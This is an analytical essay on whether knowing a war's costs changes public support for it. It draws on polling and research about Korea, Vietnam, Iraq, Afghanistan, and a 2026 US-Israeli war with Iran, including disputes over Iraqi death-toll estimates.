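# Does accurate information about a war's costs change public support for it?

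## The question and the rival theories

Leaders need some consent at home to fight a war. Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2014), in *Uplifting Manhood to Wonderful Heights?*, note that the level of domestic support affects which military options leaders have and how long they can keep fighting. In the early 1970s the political scientist John Mueller published studies of American opinion during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Many researchers have since treated a war's costs, above all the deaths of a country's own soldiers, as one cause of falling support. Outside universities, people often make the stronger claim that the public would support a war less if it knew what the war cost. Campaigners who publicise the death toll and financial cost share this assumption with governments that try to keep both out of the news.

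The costs are money and casualties (people killed or wounded). The most recent large test of the assumption is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

### From a fact to an opinion

A battlefield death can change a person's answer in a survey only if someone reports the death and the person comes across the report, believes it, and decides what it means. Even then, the person's view of the war may not change.

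Most studies of war support compare official death counts with poll results, but citizens learn about losses from the news, which reports them patchily. Althaus and colleagues read every war story in the *New York Times* on 125 sampled days, from the First World War to the Iraq war in 2006. They coded each mention of losses, however vague, counting prisoners and displaced civilians along with the killed and wounded. The 1,977 stories seldom mentioned losses and often played them down when they did. Earlier research reviewed by the team found that American television rarely gave the running total of American deaths in Iraq. The *Times* study covers one newspaper and stops before social media, so it is weak evidence about what people see in 2026. It does show that a count can rise for years without readers hearing much about it.

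Getting news to people is less of an obstacle, at least for a big war. *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that news of the Iran war had reached 77% of Americans and 66% of "passive" news consumers. But people who hear a lot about a war can still hear very little about its cost.

Whether people believe a figure for a war's costs depends partly on who supplies it, and how they interpret it depends on what other information comes with it. Althaus and colleagues describe an experiment from 2006 in which news of American deaths, given alone, made participants see a battle as less successful. When such news also included the number of enemy killed, participants were more likely to call the battle a success. Even people who believe the figure and see it as bad news may still think the war is worth fighting, or think it was a mistake but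 that abandoning it now would be worse.

### What "war support" measures

War support is approval of a war as measured by a survey question, and the level of support varies with the question asked. Two American polls, both from July 23–27, 2026, show by how much. Quinnipiac University's *6 in 10 Voters Oppose U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) covered 963 registered voters, and AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) covered 1,165 adults.

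| What the pollster asked | Pollster | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose "the U.S. military action against Iran" | Quinnipiac University | 34% support, 60% oppose |
| Worth fighting or not, considering costs and benefits to the United States | Quinnipiac University | 31% worth it, 66% not |
| Worth fighting or not | AP-NORC | 33% worth it, 64% not |
| What the United States should do next | AP-NORC | 23% continue military action, 23% stop the attacks, about 30% pause and seek a ceasefire, 24% don't know enough to say |

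People judged the war somewhat more harshly when asked to consider its costs and benefits. Among Republicans, 74% supported the military action and 67% thought the war worth fighting. The gap was larger in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly two thirds said the war had not been worth it but fewer than a quarter wanted the attacks simply to stop. The two countries had just paused their attacks when the interviews took place, which may have made "pause and negotiate" an easy answer. Even so, people who say a war was not worth fighting do not necessarily want to withdraw immediately.

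Pollsters also ask whether a war was a mistake or the wrong decision. This wording asks about the choice to start the war, and someone can regret that choice but still want to finish the war. Results also depend on how many people decline to answer. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a review of polls from the Iran war's first two months, report that 59% of Americans told Pew in March that using force had been the wrong decision, while 38% said it had been the right one. In April, CBS and YouGov asked a nearly identical question and got 51% and 30%. Both shares were eight points lower, probably because far more people in the April poll said they did not know. In late July, Rasmussen Reports' *54% See Iran War as 'Wrong Decision'* gave another figure, in the same week that Quinnipiac found 60% opposed to the war.

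Question wording and order also affect measured support. Ramsay and Gallagher found that the word "war" drew less support than "military action" or "military strikes". The highest early support for the war, an even 50–50 split in a Fox News poll, came after several other questions about Iran, including whether it posed a real threat to national security. Morris (2026), in *All the polls on the U.S. war in Iran so far*, relays a warning that this order may have nudged people towards approval. Morris's average of the better polls that week had 38% approving. Yet 54% agreed with a Trafalgar Group question that described the operation as having kept Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. A change in measured support is therefore hard to interpret unless the question stayed the same.

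### A worked example of the belief gap

Suppose a war has killed 4,000 of a country's soldiers, and everyone in the country now reads that figure. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A simple way to estimate what happens is:

**change in support = (true figure − what people believed before) × share who accept the figure × weight they give it**

The weight is the change in support, in percentage points, for each 1,000 deaths that people add to their estimate of the toll. In this example, the weight is −2 and half of all readers accept the figure.

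People who guessed 1,000 were 3,000 too low, so their support falls by 3 points (3 × 0.5 × −2 = −3). People who already knew the figure have a gap of zero, so the news doesn't change their support, however much they care about the dead. People who guessed 9,000 were 5,000 too high, so their support rises by 5 points (−5 × 0.5 × −2 = 5).

Suppose half the country guessed too low, a fifth knew the death toll, and three tenths guessed too high. Support falls in the low group, which takes 1.5 points off the national figure, and rises in the high group, which adds the same amount. National support is unchanged, even though four people in ten have changed their minds about how many soldiers died. If the newspaper reaches only 60% of the country, each of these shifts is 60% as large.

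The sum simplifies how people respond. People whose guesses are furthest off may also be the least willing to accept a correction. The weight can also vary, as in Mueller's formula, which gives early losses more weight than later ones. The sum is useful mainly because it separates three reasons why a true figure might not change people's support: they already knew it, they didn't believe it, or it didn't matter to them.

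### The rival theories

In the oldest account, citizens weigh costs against benefits. As deaths rise and the gains do not, more people conclude that the war is not worth it. Christopher Gelpi, a political scientist whom Althaus and colleagues quote, likened the public's reaction to casualties to "price sensitivity to the human cost of war". Mueller thought the cumulative total mattered, while many later researchers think recent losses matter more. On either view, the weight in the example is negative for most people, and accurate information lowers support where people had underestimated the losses. Support does tend to fall as American deaths rise, which is consistent with this account. One difficulty is that people need at least a rough idea of the losses to weigh them.

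Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, doubts that the facts of a war directly affect public support for it. On his account, people follow party leaders and rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians, officers or other prominent figures about what to think. According to a summary of his 2007 article on the political science website Good Authority, leaders of both American parties backed the Second World War after Pearl Harbor, and the public stayed behind it through terrible losses. Over Iraq, Republican leaders were strongly in favour and Democratic leaders were divided, and the public divided along the same lines. Berinsky writes that knowledge of basic facts is weak in wartime, but "the power of elite cues is not". People are likely to rely on these cues in foreign policy because, as Guisinger and Saunders observe in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2016), it is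 far from most voters' everyday concerns. Berinsky thinks events on the battlefield affect public support through the calculations of leaders. If so, a death toll that reaches voters directly should do little to change their support until a politician makes an issue of it.

Baum and Groeling (2010) take a position in between in *Reality Asserts Itself*, arguing that leaders' rhetoric and events both affect support, in proportions that change as a war goes on. Early on, the president knows far more than anyone else and can largely shape how the public sees the war. That power shrinks as other information comes in. The same cost figure might therefore have different effects in the second week and the third year.

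Other researchers think people will accept a war's costs if they expect to win or believe the cause is right. In *Success Matters*, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver argue that casualties did not by themselves drive American attitudes to the Iraq war, and that under the right conditions the public will keep supporting an operation despite heavy casualties. This view revises the cost-benefit account more than it rejects it. People still take deaths into account, but the weight they give each death depends on what they think it achieves. A report of 500 deaths could leave support unchanged if the war seems nearly won, but reduce it during a stalemate. Information about a war's progress may therefore affect support more than information about its losses.

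All of this work concerns countries that send soldiers abroad. People under attack at home may refuse to weigh deaths against outcomes at all. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024), in *At any cost*, distinguish proportional from categorical reasoning about self-defence. People who reason proportionally accept more deaths for a better outcome and fewer for a worse one, while those who reason categorically support self-defence whatever the costs. The Ukrainians in their study mostly reasoned categorically in July 2022. For someone who thinks this way, the weight on costs is close to zero, so they may know the exact death toll, believe it and grieve over it without changing their answer.

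### What each kind of study can show

Poll trends come from asking the same question repeatedly as a war goes on. They cover real wars and whole populations. They show whether support fell but are poor at showing why, because deaths, rising prices, speeches and setbacks all occur over the same months. Ramsay and Gallagher make the same point about President Trump's approval rating, which was also under pressure from tariffs and from violence by immigration agents. Differences between pollsters can also look like changes in opinion. Opposition to sending ground troops to Iran was 60% in a CNN poll at the start of the war and 78% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month later. Ramsay and Gallagher decline to call that a trend, because the firms' methods may explain some or all of the difference.

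Breaking a single poll down by party does not show why people support a war. In Quinnipiac's July survey, 69% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the United States was winning, while 74% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats supported the military action. These percentages fit three explanations. People may support a war because they expect to win it. They may instead say their side is winning because they support the war, or because their party's president is running it.

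In a natural experiment, chance rather than the researcher determines who is exposed to the information. Suppose that soldiers die in an ambush halfway through a two-week survey. People interviewed the day before and the day after should be much alike, so a difference in their answers probably reflects the news. This method measures responses to real deaths and real coverage, but the comparison covers only a few days, other news may break in the same week, and people reached early can differ from those reached late. It also measures the reaction to an event rather than to learning a war's total cost.

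In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to receive different information, then asks everyone the same question. Because assignment is random, the average difference in answers between the groups, called the treatment effect, is due to the information. This is the strongest design for showing cause. Its weakness is that the researcher shows people facts they might never have seen otherwise, and usually asks for their opinion minutes later.

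Some survey experiments describe an invented war and its losses. Respondents have no earlier belief about the death toll and little reason to dispute it, so these hypothetical-war experiments come close to measuring only the weight people give to losses. A related design asks people to choose between possible futures of a real war. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) showed 2,580 Ukrainians four pairs of military strategies each. Each strategy had randomly drawn territorial concessions, civilian and military deaths, risk of a nuclear strike and political outcome. Half the respondents saw three-month projections, with 6,000 to 24,000 military deaths, and half saw one-year projections, with 40,000 to 160,000. With enough of these choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people, and whether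 deaths matter less when the outcome is better, as they would if people were weighing deaths against outcomes.

Correction experiments give some respondents the true figure for a real matter. They test most directly whether accurate information changes support, but their results are the hardest to interpret. A treatment effect near zero could mean that respondents already knew the figure, rejected it or did not care. It could also mean that some respondents became more supportive and others less, so the changes cancelled out. Researchers can narrow down these explanations by asking respondents to guess the figure before they see it.

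## What people know about a war's costs

In *American Loss in World War Stumps Public*, published a few months before Pearl Harbor, Gallup (1941) reported Americans' estimates of their country's deaths and financial costs in the First World War. Only 6% put the death toll between 40,000 and 50,000, and only 5% put the financial cost between $18 billion and $45 billion. The accepted range for deaths was slightly too strict, since it excluded the official count of 50,510, which covers battle deaths but not deaths from disease. Still, some people guessed more than a million. Although few people knew the figures, most had an impression of scale. 87% expected a new war to cost more money than the last one, and 45% expected it to kill more Americans, while 31% expected fewer deaths.

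### American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bennett and Flickinger (2009) found in *Americans' Knowledge of U.S. Military Deaths in Iraq* that the public's estimates were more often accurate for Iraq than for three twentieth-century conflicts. They used polls in which respondents chose the toll from a few options. In Pew Research Center's *Guantanamo Prisoner Mistreatment Seen as Isolated Incidents* (2005), just over half chose the right range, as they had a year earlier. By March 2008, the share had dropped to 28% (Pew Research Center 2008). In Pew Research Center's *Knowledge of Troop Deaths in Afghanistan*, an undated report whose death tolls are consistent with late 2009, the share who answered correctly had partly recovered for Iraq but was low for Afghanistan.

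| War and date of poll | Correct answer | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, April 2004 | 500 to 1,000 | 55% | 28% | 10% |
| Iraq, June 2005 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 54% | 17% | 24% |
| Iraq, August 2007 | about 3,500 | 54% | – | – |
| Iraq, March 2008 | about 4,000 | 28% | 46% | 23% |
| Iraq, about late 2009 | about 4,300 | 42% | 22% | 30% |
| Afghanistan, about late 2009 | about 900 | 25% | – | 52% |

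The better scores somewhat overstate what people knew. In June 2005, when more than 1,700 Americans had died, someone who believed the toll was 1,050 still counted as right. In 2008, 28% chose the correct answer from four options, only slightly more than the quarter or so expected from blind guessing. But people weren't guessing blindly. The most popular answer, chosen by 35%, was 3,000, a toll the war had passed more than a year before. Many people seem to have learned the figure once and then stopped updating it.

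People had fewer chances to update their knowledge of the war's toll. The war's share of news coverage fell from 15% in July 2007 to 3% the following February. Public interest in the war fell too, so it is hard to tell whether less coverage or less interest made people less informed. The decline differed little by party. The share who knew the toll fell from 53% to 26% among Republicans and from 59% to 29% among independents. College graduates had been slightly more likely than others to know the toll in August, but that difference disappeared.

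On Afghanistan, by contrast, half of people overestimated the death toll. They chose 1,500 or 2,500 when it was about 900, perhaps because they had the larger losses in Iraq in mind. The true figure would have been better news than they expected, although campaigners who publicise a death toll usually assume that people underestimate it.

Bennett and Flickinger analysed five polls from 2004 to 2008 and found that age and gender predicted who knew the death toll in all five, and that education and attention to the news usually did. In June 2005, 41% of people under 30 chose the right range, compared with 61% of those over 50. But in the late-2009 results, people who said they followed either war very closely were no more likely than anyone else to know how many Americans had died in it.

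### The AP poll of February 2007

Multiple-choice questions give people hints. Interviewers for AP/Ipsos' *Military/Civilian Deaths in Iraq Study* (2007) instead asked 1,002 American adults for their best guess of how many Iraqi civilians, as well as American soldiers, had died in the war.

When about 3,100 American soldiers had died in the Iraq war, Americans' median guess was 2,974. Henderson, Olander and Roberts (2009), in *Reporting Iraqi civilian fatalities in a time of war*, call Americans "remarkably accurate" on this evidence. The median was close because high and low guesses balanced, but many individual guesses were far off. Some 18% of people guessed 2,000 or fewer and 19% guessed more than 4,000, so about 37% were wrong by roughly 900 deaths or more.

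Most respondents underestimated how many Iraqi civilians had died in the war, and the median guess was 9,890. Estimates at the time put the toll at at least about 54,000, and possibly much higher, according to the Associated Press story on the poll in the Southeast Missourian. The United Nations mission in Iraq had counted more than 34,000 deaths in 2006 alone. For the whole war, 52% of respondents guessed 10,000 or fewer, and another 21% guessed no more than 50,000.

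### How deaths reach the news

Readers of the *New York Times* stories described in the previous section would seldom have seen the figures. Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2011), in *Assumed Transmission in Political Science*, found that only 11% of war stories on an average day mentioned American deaths. Of the 1,977 stories, 41 gave the total since the war began and 16 compared losses over time. The running total appeared on 64% of the sampled days during the Iraq war, up from 15% in the earlier wars, but 16 of the 25 Iraq stories that gave it were "Names of the Dead" lists, brief items that ran, on average, on page 12.

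In 2004 and 2005, half the public could still choose the right range for the toll, which suggests that people don't need to see it often. Seeing or hearing a rounded number every few months would be enough, and some people will have got it from television.

The amount of coverage also had no relation to how many Americans had recently died. *Times* stories mentioned deaths more often when they described combat and less often when the war was going well, whatever the actual losses. People who read a lot about deaths are therefore likely to be reading about a war that is going badly. If they turn against it, it is hard to tell whether the deaths or the setbacks changed their minds.

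Henderson and colleagues tried to explain the gap between American and Iraqi deaths in the AP poll. They searched 11 American newspapers and five from other countries for articles from March 2003 to March 2008 that gave a number for deaths in Iraq. They separated reports of particular killings from tallies of deaths over a period of time.

| Articles | American papers: coalition deaths | American papers: Iraqi civilian deaths | Middle Eastern papers: coalition deaths | Middle Eastern papers: Iraqi civilian deaths |
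|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular killings | 7,151 | 4,445 | 495 | 923 |
| Tallies | 4,701 | 1,972 | 109 | 112 |

By conservative estimates, at least 20 Iraqis had died for every coalition soldier, which means the American papers published roughly 30 times as many articles per coalition death as per Iraqi death. That ratio exaggerates the neglect of Iraqi deaths a little, because one article about a market bombing can cover a hundred deaths. Each American paper also published an average of about three tallies of Iraqi deaths a month, compared with seven for coalition troops. But many of the Iraqi tallies probably covered only a single month or year, and readers are unlikely to add up a series of monthly tolls.

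The comparison has weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges. The American papers were the reviewers' hometown papers, each reviewer judged doubtful cases alone, and the search left out television, where most Americans got their news. The comparison also can't distinguish scarce coverage from a simpler explanation, which is that the Pentagon published one figure for American deaths that every outlet could repeat, while there was no agreed figure for Iraqi deaths.

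### What an accurate figure would be

One of the two main ways to count war deaths is to collect reports of them. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, lists violent civilian deaths from press stories and adds records from morgues, hospitals and aid groups. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* uses its records of 92,614 deaths in the war's first five years. A count like this misses deaths that nobody reported. The project called its total "certain to be an underestimate", and its co-founder Hamit Dardagan told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was probably recording "around half or more" of civilian deaths.

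The other method is the household survey. Interviewers visit a sample of homes, usually in clusters of neighbours, and ask who has died since the war began. Researchers then scale the answers up to the whole population. A survey can find deaths that no newspaper covered, but when the sample is small, each reported death adds a great many to the estimate. In a 2006 *Lancet* survey by Burnham and colleagues, one cluster with 24 deaths in a single month accounts for about 50,000 deaths in the national estimate.

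Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, has compared the sources that cover the war from its start, which are Iraq Body Count and six surveys: the Iraq Living Conditions Survey, two *Lancet* surveys (by Roberts and colleagues and by Burnham and colleagues), the Iraq Family Health Survey, a poll by the firm Opinion Research Business, and the University Collaborative Iraq Mortality Study. The figures below are from Spagat (2024), *The Violent Death Toll from the Iraq War*. They include combatants because the surveys didn't separate fighters from civilians.

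| Source | Sample | From March 2003 to | Violent deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey | 21,668 households | May 2004 | 24,000 | 18,000–29,000 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 983 households | September 2004 | 260,000 | 65,000–640,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households | June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 households | mid-2006 | 670,000 | 440,000–940,000 |
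| Opinion Research Business | 2,163 interviews | August 2007 | 1,033,000 | 946,000–1,120,000 |
| University Collaborative study | 1,976 households | June 2011 | 200,000 | 140,000–270,000 |
| Iraq Body Count, with combatants added | reported deaths | 2023 | about 300,000 | – |

The ranges are 95% uncertainty intervals, except for the Opinion Research Business range, which is the firm's own and is far too narrow for its sample. The different dates can't explain the disagreement, because the Burnham survey and the Iraq Family Health Survey cover almost the same months, and the bottom of the Burnham range is still nearly twice the top of the Iraq Family Health Survey range.

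Spagat would discard the three highest surveys. Roberts and colleagues sampled close to a few main roads. The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose basic facts about the 2006 survey's methods. Opinion Research Business got results that don't fit its own earlier and later polls in Iraq. The remaining sources agree fairly well, and the extended Iraq Body Count series falls near the middle of their estimates. Spagat thinks 300,000 violent deaths is roughly right for the first twenty years of the war, though the true number could "at a stretch" be twice that.

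Neither camp in this dispute is neutral. Spagat has published with Iraq Body Count's founders, and Les Roberts, who led the first *Lancet* survey and co-wrote the second, is also the third author of the newspaper comparison. In that comparison, Henderson and colleagues argue that a count drawn from the press has the press's biases. This objection is fair in principle, but the two largest household surveys weaken it, because they didn't rely on newspapers and still produced estimates far below the *Lancet* figures. The Iraq Family Health Survey's estimate was 151,000 deaths, even after adjustments that roughly doubled it.

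The typical American guess in 2007 was too low by any of these figures. The Iraq Living Conditions Survey's lower bound of 18,000 includes combatants but covers only the first fourteen months, and it is still nearly double the median guess for almost four years. The size of the gap depends on the estimate used. The Associated Press's starting figure is about five times the median guess. Henderson and colleagues put the gap at tenfold or more and note that some estimates make it fiftyfold. A researcher who wants to give people accurate information about Iraqi deaths first has to choose among these estimates.

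The choice gets harder if the toll includes indirect deaths, such as those of patients who die because a hospital has closed. Researchers usually estimate such a toll as excess deaths, which are all deaths during the war minus the number expected at the pre-war death rate. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the pre-war rate was known. Spagat's and Iraq Body Count's totals cover only violent deaths. AP/Ipsos asked how many Iraqi civilians "have died in Iraq" since the war began, and a respondent could reasonably have counted only violent deaths or included indirect ones.

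### Knowing the toll and judging the war

People can be concerned about a war's toll without knowing how large it is. In September 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) found that eight in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about starvation among Palestinians in Gaza. Their concern doesn't show whether they believed a thousand people had died or a hundred thousand.

Before asking people to estimate either toll, interviewers for the AP poll asked whether the number of American military casualties in Iraq had been acceptable, and then asked the same about Iraqi civilian casualties. In both cases 77% said the number was unacceptable, even though people knew the American toll roughly and underestimated the Iraqi one by a factor of five or more. They may not have based their answers on a number at all. Or they may have thought 10,000 civilian deaths was already far too many, in which case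 hearing that the toll was 54,000 would not have changed their answers.

Bennett and Flickinger report that people's estimates of American deaths were correlated with their opinions about policy in Iraq. But people who knew the death toll also differed from the rest in age and, usually, in education and attention to the news, any of which could affect what someone thinks of a war. People's opinions could also affect what they know, if opponents of a war pay more attention to its deaths.

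Christopher Gelpi, the political scientist who compared casualties to a price, expected that a better idea of the Iraqi death toll would do little to change American attitudes, according to the Southeast Missourian. The poll could not test this. Interviewers asked near the start whether going to war was a mistake, and 61% said it was. They later asked people to guess the death tolls, but did not then tell them the real figures and ask about the war again.

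## Polls taken as the losses mount

The AP poll recorded opinion at a single point in the Iraq war. To see whether support falls as the toll grows, researchers compare the toll with answers to a poll question repeated over months or years. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), on Korea and Vietnam, was the first book to do this in depth.

### Mueller's curve

Mueller found that support followed the logarithm of total casualties:

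**support = a − b × log₁₀(total casualties)**

A base-10 logarithm goes up by one each time a number grows tenfold, so it is 2 for 100, 3 for 1,000 and 4 for 10,000. Support therefore falls by b percentage points with each tenfold rise in casualties, while a sets the height of the curve. If a were 100 and b were 15 (both invented), support would be 70% at 100 casualties, 55% at 1,000 and 40% at 10,000. Support falls as much between 100 and 1,000 casualties as between 1,000 and 10,000, although ten times as many people are killed or wounded in the second interval.

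Bahador and Walker summarise Mueller's explanation in *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* Some people back a war at the start despite serious misgivings, and early losses are enough to end their support. The remaining supporters are more committed and get used to the news. They begin to turn against the war only much later, when losses run to tens of thousands. The formula doesn't capture this last stage, because a logarithmic curve only gets flatter with each further casualty. If Mueller is right about the early stage, by the time a death toll is published late in a war, most of the supporters it could have persuaded have already left.

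### Total losses or recent losses

The political scientists Scott Gartner and Gary Segura objected in 1998 that a running total of losses can only go up. The number of days since a war began also only goes up, so support that falls as the total rises may be falling for other reasons, such as weariness or the end of an early burst of patriotism. A running total also can't explain why support sometimes recovers. Recent losses might explain it, because they fall as well as rise.

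Gartner and Segura pooled monthly data from Korea and Vietnam and compared casualties in the latest 120 days with those in the 120 days before. Recent casualties predicted opposition to the war better than total casualties did when losses were rising, but worse when losses were falling. One likely reason is that a few months of lower losses won't change the mind of someone who already thinks the war has caused too many casualties.

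Bahador and Walker tested both ideas on Iraq. They averaged 439 polls by month, from March 2003 to December 2008, and compared the averages with American deaths, leaving out the wounded. Total deaths predicted support fairly well, with support falling by an estimated 17.2 points for each tenfold rise in deaths. This reading assumes a base-ten logarithm. They don't state the base, but it must be ten, because a natural logarithm would imply a fall of about 70 points over the war.

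| Period | American deaths to date | Support | Actual fall | Fall on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 to August 2004 | 65 to 982 | 72% to 49% | 23 points | 20 points |
| August 2004 to December 2008 | 982 to 4,221 | 49% to 35% | 14 points | 11 points |

Deaths in the latest month did not detectably improve the prediction of support. When monthly deaths rose or fell by more than half, support moved in the expected direction the following month only about half the time. Milestones such as 2,000 or 3,000 deaths also made no clear difference, but the 1,000th death did when tested alone.

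Bahador and Walker conclude that total losses mattered most, but their results support Gartner and Segura more than they suggest. Recent deaths predicted lower support while losses were rising, and total deaths did so while losses were falling. When they swapped the two, neither predicted support. They discount this result because they think the swapped version fits slightly better on two standard measures. However, lower scores on these measures mean a better fit, and the original version, Gartner and Segura's, scores lower on both (318 against 324, and 337 against 344).

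Support for the war did not recover when it became less deadly. Monthly deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 14 in December 2008, but support stayed between 33% and 40%, which is consistent with both accounts.

### What else was changing in Iraq

The objection about time applies strongly to Iraq. From February 2004 to February 2008 the death toll rose by roughly 800 to 950 a year, so anyone could have estimated it from the date. Bahador and Walker included the number of days in one model, and it made no detectable difference. But they entered days linearly and deaths as a logarithm. Support fell quickly and then slowly, which favours any measure that flattens out, so the logarithm of days might have done as well as the logarithm of deaths.

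Some of the steep early fall may have come from people drifting back to an earlier opinion without giving much thought to the death toll. Support for the war had risen by up to 20 points in the last months before the invasion, as people rallied round the flag, and it fell by about the same amount in the first year.

Individual months are just as hard to interpret. In December 2003 deaths fell by half, from 82 to 40, and support rose from 55% to 61%, but American forces also captured Saddam Hussein that month. The largest monthly change in the series came in March 2004, when support dropped from 63% to 54%. February had been the least deadly month of the war so far, with 20 deaths, but the insurgency was gaining strength, and deaths rose again in March.

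All these comparisons use official counts, not what people believed the toll to be. In the Pew polls described earlier, the share of Americans who knew the toll fell from 54% in August 2007 to 28% in March 2008. Average support was 34% in both months. The comparison is crude, since most people still knew that thousands had died, but it gives no sign that support depended on knowing the latest figure.

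The curve suggests that a correction would have had little effect by then. Support is only about 2 points lower at 4,000 deaths than at 3,000. In March 2008, 35% of people thought the toll was 3,000. Telling all of them that it was 4,000 would have lowered national support by less than one point, even if the whole relationship between deaths and support were causal and worked through people's beliefs about the toll.

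Baum and Groeling offer a different reason for the flattening. They combined data from more than 200 surveys with a survey of their own and an analysis of news coverage from 2003 to 2007. They expected official rhetoric to lose its early influence on opinion, and each new speech or event to matter less over time unless events changed direction and the change lasted. On this view, a death in the fifth year changes few minds because people have already heard a great deal about the war, whatever the total number of deaths.

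### Opposition before losses in Iran

In Iraq, opposition grew as losses mounted, but much of the opposition to the Iran war came before the losses. A week before the attack, YouGov (2026) found that 27% of Americans supported using force against Iran and 49% opposed it. In the first full week of March, YouGov asked a similar question and found 38% in support and 47% opposed. Some undecided people had apparently come to support the war, but PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reported 44% support in a Marist poll that week, about the same as in January.

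Ramsay and Gallagher found no poll from the war's first two months in which a majority backed it. By comparison, 90% of Americans favoured the attack on Afghanistan in 2001, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026). In a late-2025 survey by the Reagan Foundation (2025), however, 60% of Americans approved of that summer's brief strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

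American deaths came in clusters. The first three were announced on March 1 (Finley, *3 U.S. service members killed and 5 seriously wounded in Iran operation*, 2026). The Pentagon gave no total for the wounded until March 10 (The Washington Times, 2026). The death toll was 13 by March 16 (Local 10, 2026) and was still 13 on March 25 (Little Apple Post, *US troop casualties in the Iran war continue to climb*, 2026) and April 8 (Army Times, 2026). The military classed six of those deaths as non-hostile. Iran killed no more American troops until July 17 (Washington Examiner, *Timeline*, 2026). *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026), a report on the Chicago Council's July survey, gives the latest total among these sources, 18 dead and 624 wounded.

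The table sets these tolls beside the nearest Reuters/Ipsos polls. The Jewish Virtual Library compiled the March and April figures, which show how many people approved or disapproved of "U.S. military strikes against Iran". The July figure comes from *Just one in three Americans back Iran war* (Erickson and Lange, 2026).

| Date of toll | US dead | US wounded | Dates of poll | Approve | Disapprove |
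|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 3 | 5 seriously | February 28–March 1 | 27% | 43% |
| March 10 | 7 | about 140 | March 6–9 | 29% | 43% |
| March 16 | 13 | about 200 | March 13–15 | 38% | 58% |
| March 25 | 13 | 290 | March 27–29 | 35% | 60% |
| April 8 | 13 | 381 | April 10–12 | 35% | 60% |
| About the end of July | 18 | 624 | late July | one in three | – |

The jump in mid-March probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. Nearly 30% of people gave no opinion in the first two polls and only 4% in the next, which suggests that Ipsos changed the answers it offered. Over the next four months, approval fell by about five points.

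Deaths explain little of the difference in support between the Iran strikes and the Iraq war. Approval of the Iran strikes was 35% when 13 Americans had died. Support for the Iraq war did not fall that low until 2007, after about 3,500 American deaths. The poll questions differed, but not by enough to explain the gap.

The number of wounded kept rising, but the public could follow it only roughly. The Pentagon published casualty statistics only by month. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, found records of 70 casualties on March 18, a daily figure the Pentagon had never reported.

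Fox News polls show that a trend can seem to confirm Mueller's curve even when its timing doesn't fit. Fox asked whether people supported "the current U.S. military action against Iran". Support was 50% at the start of March, 45% in mid-April and 40% in mid-May. On the curve for Iraq, support should fall 11 points as deaths rise from 3 to 13, which is close to the actual fall of 10. But deaths had reached 13 by mid-March, and half of the fall came after mid-April, during the months when Iran killed no American troops.

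Some of the movement is also noise. Support for the war in YouGov's polls rose from 28% in late March to 34% a week later, a bigger change than the whole decline in the Reuters/Ipsos series.

### Support by party

The start of the war widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats. YouGov asked about overthrowing Iran's government just before the attack and again as it began. Net support (the share in favour minus the share against) rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans and fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats. Over the next two months, opposition to the war grew among Democrats and independents in YouGov polls, which asked about attacking Iran in February and about the war itself from March.

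| YouGov poll | All opposed | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 20–23 | 49% | 62% | 38% | – |
| March 27–30 | 59% | 88% | – | – |
| April 3–6 | 53% | 84% | 57% | 21% |
| April 17–20 | 58% | 89% | 66% | 20% |

Ipsos' *How public opinion on the Iran war has evolved*, written seven weeks into the war, reported that support in polling averages had held steady at just under 40% while opposition rose as people made up their minds. Many of the new opponents had probably been undecided.

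Republicans were less united than they appear in the table. In late March, 79% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement supported the war, compared with 33% of other Republicans. In April, more of those other Republicans called the war the right decision than the wrong one, by 18 points. By mid-July, YouGov found that more of them called it the wrong decision, by 20 points. This shift came before the deaths of July 17, since the July poll ended on the 13th.

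### The July deaths and after

At least three American troops died in Jordan and Iraq between July 17 and July 19. In polls that followed, Reuters/Ipsos recorded its lowest support for the war since the first days, and Quinnipiac its lowest since it began asking in March. In AP-NORC polls, Republican approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell from 71% in June to 61% in late July. These results could be a reaction to the casualties, but they could also reflect the recent collapse of a ceasefire, heavier strikes by both sides, and the prospect of a longer war.

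The deaths did not clearly change whether people thought the war was worth fighting. Smeltz and El Baz report that 68% said it was not worth the costs in a survey that ran from July 10 to 21, so many people answered before the deaths. In AP-NORC's poll, which began on July 23, the figure was 64%. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the lower figure is not evidence that this share fell, but there is no sign that it rose sharply.

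Smeltz and El Baz also compare the Iran war with Iraq, and the number of deaths alone does not easily explain the result. In 2012 and again in 2020, 67% of Americans said the Iraq war had not been worth fighting, after more than 4,000 American deaths. Almost the same share said the Iran war was not worth its costs after 18 American deaths. Opinion on Iran was more partisan, though, with 91% of Democrats and 76% of independents saying the war was not worth its costs and 63% of Republicans saying it was.

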